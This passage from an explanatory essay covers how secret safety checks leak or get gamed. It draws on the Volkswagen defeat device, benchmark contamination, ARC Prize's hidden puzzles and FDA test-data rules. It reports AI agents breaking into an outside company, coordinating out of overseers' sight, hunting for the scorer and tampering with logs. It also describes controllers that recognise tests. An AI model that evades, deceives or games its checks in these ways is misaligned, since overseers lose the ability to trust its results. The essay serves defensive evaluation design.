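They can also measure this for the simulator by giving a copy to a separate team and asking it to find unsafe plans that pass. To judge which plans are unsafe, the team needs other evidence. It could use a third simulator that includes deposits and treat its results as the truth for the exercise. Suppose the team finds an unsafe plan that passes in 30 of 40 attempts. The false-pass rate against a searcher with a copy is then about 75%, compared with 2% for plans from a search that never used the checker. If the team rarely succeeds, that is encouraging, but another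 team with more time or a better optimizer might succeed more often. Team members shouldn't design plans for the reactor afterwards, because they now know what the simulator gets wrong.

If the check would be worth nothing after publication, its real false-pass rate depends on the probability L that the simulator has already leaked. Suppose a searcher with a copy can always find an unsafe plan that passes, and a searcher without one gets an unsafe plan through 2% of the time. For a single unsafe submission, the rate is

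(1 − L) × 2% + L × 100%.

A 10% chance of a leak raises an unsafe plan's chance of passing from 2% to 11.8%. To keep it below 5%, the engineers would have to be about 97% sure that nothing has leaked. A more accurate simulator would barely lower that figure, because even if it never passed an unsafe plan from a searcher without a copy, they would still have to be 95% sure.

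## How secret checks have been exposed in practice

A searcher can learn about a checker without receiving any verdicts from it. The test may be in a public rulebook, in a model's training data, or on another company's server, or the searcher may break in and look for it.

### A test in the rulebook

Carmakers must show that the cars they sell in the United States meet limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), from the Office of Inspector General of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains how the agency checks this. A car drives on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The main test lasts 1,874 seconds, and federal regulations set out when the car must accelerate and slow down. Four other tests cover highway driving, aggressive driving, hot days and cold days.

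Publishing the test procedure made sense. Manufacturers run every test and the EPA repeats only some, so both need the same procedure to get comparable results.

From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that recognised emissions tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice of violation, which lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the signs the software used. The cars ran their full emission controls only during a test. In normal driving, those with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000.

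The EPA missed the software for about seven model years. A 2014 West Virginia University study of emissions from diesel cars in use first alerted the agency. Roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded Volkswagen's unusual emissions earlier, but people noticed only when they went back over the data.

The EPA told its inspector general that diesels made up too small a share of cars to merit special attention, and that Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, though the law required it to. The EPA also admitted relying only on the standard tests to check manufacturers' results.

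Carmakers can also fit a car to a published test without cheating. The EPA Office of Inspector General notes that the gap between test and on-road emissions has widened as manufacturers optimise their cars for the tests. A searcher with a leaked list of test conditions could overfit a plan in the same way.

### Unannounced tests

On 25 September 2015, a week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned manufacturers in a letter that it might test any vehicle under any conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The EPA named no driving patterns and told manufacturers only that testing might take longer and put more miles on their cars. ABC News reported that the EPA had decided to keep the new tests secret from carmakers (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*).

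The letter cited an existing regulation, so the EPA had not needed a new law. It could have run such tests years earlier.

The EPA began running the new tests on every 2015 and 2016 light-duty diesel model on sale in the US. According to an agency statement that ScienceBlog reposted, this led directly to a second notice of violation on 2 November, 38 days after the letter. The notice covered Volkswagen's larger diesel engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen then told the EPA that since 2009 all its US cars with these engines had contained a defeat device, software that weakens the emission controls in normal driving.

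The regulators knew where to look by then, so this case doesn't show that unannounced tests usually catch cheating within six weeks. California's air regulator, CARB (2015), told Volkswagen in a letter that it was particularly interested in the larger engines because the company had already admitted cheating with the smaller ones. The EPA's later results are better evidence. In January 2017, the agency issued a notice to another manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, over an illegal defeat device in some of its diesel cars and trucks.

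The EPA now varies the standard tests, uses new ones, and measures exhaust on the road with portable equipment. Its inspector general suggested that telling manufacturers roughly what to expect, without revealing the methods, could improve communication and compliance. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well, since the emission limits stay public and the agency can easily replace a driving pattern that leaks. But the extra tests take staff time, and the staff had not grown with the workload. The inspector general wanted written procedures partly so that the EPA would be less likely to drop the tests when money was short.

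### Plans that recognise a test

A held-out check freezes the plan before testing it. That would not have stopped Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. The software included a rule for telling the two apart, and freezing the software would have left that rule in place.

A controller that reads sensors and adjusts the coolant flow can react to a test, unlike a cooling plan that only lists the flow for each minute and takes no measurements. Suppose such a controller overheats the reactor in 3% of normal conditions, but always uses enough coolant when it detects a test. If it detects every test, it will pass any number of trials. If it detects 90% of them, it overheats the reactor in only 0.3% of trials and has a 41% chance of passing 299, compared with about one in 9,000 if it detected none. Running more trials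 would measure the 0.3% more precisely but would not reveal the 3% rate in normal conditions.

An ordinary optimization program that has never queried the checker can't learn to recognise it by trial and error, but it can accidentally produce a controller that works better in the check than in the plant. If both simulators give the controller perfectly smooth sensor readings, for example, it may work well with those and badly with the plant's noisy ones. The EPA Office of Inspector General similarly notes that a defeat device in a car can result from poor design or from engineers misunderstanding how parts of the engine interact. A designer who knows how the engineers run their tests, or a capable AI agent that writes the controller, could also deliberately build in a way to recognise the check.

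The engineers can make a test harder to recognize by giving the controller only the readings it needs. For example, it doesn't need the date, which might reveal that the jacket has just been cleaned. They can also add noise recorded in the plant to the simulated readings. In a real trial, they can avoid adding instruments that the controller could detect, and not tell the designers which batches count as tests.

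They can also change a test slightly and compare the results. A sound controller should react only a little to a harmless change, such as starting the batch an hour later. If the reactor runs much hotter, the controller may have stopped recognising the test. The EPA's variations on its standard tests work this way. Measurements after acceptance also help, because a controller that behaves well only in tests will show higher temperatures in ordinary batches. But that evidence may come too late for the reactor.

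Disclosure is less reliable. US rules require carmakers to list and justify any feature that changes the emission controls in response to conditions such as temperature or speed, but Volkswagen left its software off the list.

### A benchmark that models had already read

A test's questions can also appear in a language model's training data, and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for programming ability, was especially vulnerable to this. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its 500 problems come from real bug reports and requests for changes in 12 open-source software projects. The projects had also published their solutions, so the benchmark depended on models not having learned from those pages.

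OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies routinely reported their scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop relying on it, so the benchmark was useful for about 18 months at most. Nobody outside the companies can say when a model first trained on one of its solutions, and it may have happened before the benchmark existed.

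The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were limiting progress. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct programs. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

These two faults can partly hide each other. A faulty test lowers the score of a model that solves the problem correctly, while exposure raises the score of a model that couldn't have solved it unaided. If a test requires a detail that is missing from the problem statement, a model that remembers the original solution may still pass, which makes the test look sound.

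OpenAI sells models that the benchmark ranks, so it has some stake in how the benchmark is judged. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed".

The benchmark was hard to replace. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. The reactor engineers can draw 299 new test conditions in seconds, whereas writing new programming problems takes skilled work and introduces new faults.

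### Puzzles on other companies' servers

ARC Prize keeps two sets of puzzles secret. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 "semi-private" puzzles and 120 private ones, alongside a public set for practice. The two secret sets have different levels of protection, mainly because of whose computers run the model.

The organisation uses the private puzzles to score its public competition. Participants submit programs that run on Kaggle without internet access, so a program can't send a puzzle to its maker. Participants must also publish their solutions before they receive official private scores, which lets other people check the code for memorised answers. Only a few trusted parties can see the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this set "theoretically free from leakage". The word "theoretically" is needed because nobody can prove that a file was never copied.

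Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't hand over their best models to outside evaluators. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, and that anyone who obtained a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, would have most of what the company paid for. The evaluator also wants to keep the test private, but to run it, either the company has to share the model or the evaluator has to share the test.

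To test a model on the semi-private puzzles, ARC Prize sends each puzzle to the company's servers, where the model returns an answer. The company doesn't receive the official solution, but that is little protection. ARC Prize deliberately chooses puzzles that people can solve, so an employee who kept a copy could work out the answer.

ARC Prize therefore requires each company to agree not to keep the data. It also switches off web search during tests, because a search could send part of a puzzle to another company. It acknowledges that some puzzles may still leak over time, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

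ARC Prize also watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Anyone can train on the public ones, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private set may have leaked. This check is useful but fairly imprecise. The gap also narrows when a model solves nearly everything in both sets, and sets that differ in difficulty will show a gap even if neither has leaked.

The reactor engineers would face the same choice if a design team refused to hand over its controller and offered to run it on the team's own computers. The engineers would have to send the team their test conditions and treat those conditions as public afterwards. They could use fresh conditions for each check and reveal each minute's readings only after the controller had responded to the previous minute's, so that it could not base early decisions on later events. They would also have to make sure that the team ran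 the same controller in the test and in the plant.

### Agents that looked for the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets and was not part of the test. OpenAI then let outside investigators study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

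About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main purpose of the attack was to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The secret in this case was how the scorer told a genuine success from a false one. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, sometimes by tampering with logs.

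OpenAI has admitted its models' role in the attack. METR has since asked AI companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

The investigation was short, with six days of work on OpenAI's premises, and it covered agents whose task was to exploit security flaws. Agents with other tasks might be less inclined to break into anything. The findings are still strong evidence that a capable searcher may look for the checker instead of waiting for its verdicts, since learning how the checker works may be easier than designing a safe plan.

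If such an agent designs the cooling plan, the engineers should assume it may look beyond the computer that holds the checker. Copies or descriptions of the simulator may exist in backups, in emails, or with the contractor who built it. The agents in the July incident attacked a company that OpenAI did not control, so securing the engineers' own network may not be enough.

### Who may handle the checker

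Medical regulators have faced a milder version of this problem for years. Computer-assisted detection software marks possible signs of disease, such as tumours, on X-rays and other scans. To test it, a manufacturer needs many scans with reliable diagnoses. These are hard to collect, so manufacturers want to reuse them, but each use gives developers a chance to adapt the software to those particular scans.

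*Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has a section on reusing test data. The FDA advises manufacturers to separate the staff who run the tests from everyone who develops the software, and to let only summary results leave the testing group. Manufacturers should log who used the data, under what test conditions and with what results. They should also draw each test at random from a collection that grows over time, set a small limit on how often they use any one case, and retire cases that no longer represent current practice.

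Random draws from a large collection limit the damage from a leak. Suppose the reactor engineers hold 3,000 records of real feed and weather and draw 299 for each check. Two draws will share about 30 records. If a searcher obtains the whole first draw and patches an unsafe plan for every condition in it, the plan must still pass on about 269 new conditions in the second. A plan that overheats in 1% of the new conditions would pass with probability 6.7%, compared with 5% if nothing had leaked. If the engineers reused the first draw, the patched plan would be certain to pass. If each record can be used at most twice, the collection is enough for about 20 checks.

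The simulator is the same in every check, so limiting reuse doesn't protect it, and the engineers have to control who can open it. The people who maintain it should not design plans or answer designers' questions about why a plan failed. The EPA Office of Inspector General found similar controls at the EPA, where employees' roles determine what they can see in the compliance database and conflict-of-interest rules help keep knowledge from reaching carmakers. It also counted low staff turnover as a safeguard. Low turnover helps because logs and permissions can't remove what former employees remember.

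Funding can create a conflict of interest as well. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but says donors get no access to the secret puzzles. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it.

An access log is useful only if the person or program looking for the simulator can't edit it, as the attempted tampering in July shows, so it should be kept on a separate system. Even then, the log may record that an engineer opened the simulator but not whether the engineer photographed the screen. The engineers can also add decoys, such as a false copy of the simulator that nobody has a reason to open. If the copy is opened, the engineers know that a person or program is looking for the real simulator, and they can replace it before trusting another pass.

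An unsafe plan is more likely to pass when more people have access to the simulator. Suppose that each person has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it and that, as in the earlier leak calculation, an unsafe plan always passes after a leak and passes 2% of the time otherwise. With ten people, an unsafe plan submitted after a year has an 11.4% chance of passing. With three people, the chance is 4.9% after a year, just below the engineers' limit of 5%, and 7.7% after two years. The 1% is a guess, and the engineers would have no good way to measure it, but on these figures even a simulator that three people can access needs replacing after about a year.
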